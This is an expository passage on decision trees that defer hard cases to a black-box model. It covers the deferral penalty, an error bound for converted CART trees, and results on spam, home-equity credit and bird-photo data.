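Suppose λ, the penalty for deferring, is 0.10. If the tree is wrong on about 30% of the cases in a leaf and the black box on about 12%, the leaf defers, because the black box's error rate plus the penalty is 0.22, which is less than 0.30. If the tree is wrong on only about 15%, it makes the prediction itself, even though the black box would be more accurate. Raising λ makes the tree predict more cases itself and usually makes the whole system less accurate.

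The simplest of the three methods grows an ordinary CART tree and then applies this rule to each leaf. The second, PI-CART, accounts for the option to defer when choosing each question. It favours questions that separate cases the black box handles well from cases it handles badly. The third searches for the best tree overall.

Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on how much the simple method can lose by ignoring deferral while the tree grows. Let r be the error rate of CART's tree when it answers everything, and r* the lowest error rate of any tree of the permitted kind. If the black box is equally accurate in every part of the data, then for any limit on the share of cases deferred, the simple method's error exceeds the best possible by at most

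r(1 − 2r*).

(Strictly, the result concerns the trade-offs that varying λ can reach, and allows choosing between trees at random.)

Let z be the black box's error rate plus λ, the penalty for deferring a case. The converted tree's loss is at most r, because it could answer every case, and at most z, because it could defer every case. In any leaf, the majority answer is wrong at most half the time. Deferring can therefore reduce a leaf's loss to 2z times its original value at best, so no tree can have a loss below 2z × r* when z is below a half. The gap between the upper and lower limits is widest when z equals r, where it is r − 2r × r*.

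If no tree is better than CART's, the limit on the gap peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when r is 25%. Two further terms account for imperfect conversion and for a black box whose accuracy varies across the data. The limit is rather loose, since it still allows a tree that is wrong 10% of the time to lose up to 8 points, which is most of its error.

In experiments on 15 real data sets, the simple method of converting CART trees was only slightly less accurate than the alternatives. Its accuracy, averaged over all levels of deferral, was 84.8%, compared with 85.4% for both PI-CART and the full search. Those two methods did clearly better on artificial data where the black box was reliable in one half and no better than chance in the other. An organisation could check whether its own network has such uneven reliability before trying anything more complicated than CART.

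How much the tree can answer varies a lot. On 4,601 emails, where a boosted ensemble identified spam with 94.7% accuracy, the system with a converted CART tree gave these results:

| Share of emails the tree answered | Accuracy of tree and ensemble together |
|---|---|
| 31% | 93.6% |
| 54% | 90.9% |
| 80% | 83.0% |

Staying within about a percentage point of the ensemble's accuracy left more than two-thirds of the decisions unexplained. The trade-off was better on a dataset of 10,459 applications for home-equity credit. A converted CART tree that classified every case was 69.6% accurate, and a boosted ensemble was 73.0% accurate. A PI-CART tree that classified 82% of cases and deferred the rest reached 71.7%, recovering 62% of the ensemble's accuracy advantage over the converted tree without distillation.

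Most of the black boxes in these tests were random forests, but a test on photographs of 200 bird species used a neural network. A tree of depth 8 used 112 named traits, such as the colour of the bill, to classify 57% of the photographs, and an image network handled those the tree could not classify. The combined system was as accurate as one that used a small neural network to classify every bird from its trait scores. Another network had to detect the traits, so a readable path through the tree could still be based on a wrong description of the bird.

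Deferring cases to a network loses some of a tree's advantages. An old payment system that can run only simple rules cannot call a network for one payment in five. A validator still has to examine the network, and a lender still has to explain its decision to applicants whose cases the tree deferred. These are likely to be borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation. A lender could send them to a credit officer instead of a network, but Schwartz and colleagues did not test this. They also trained their trees on recorded outcomes, so it is unknown whether a taught tree would defer less often.
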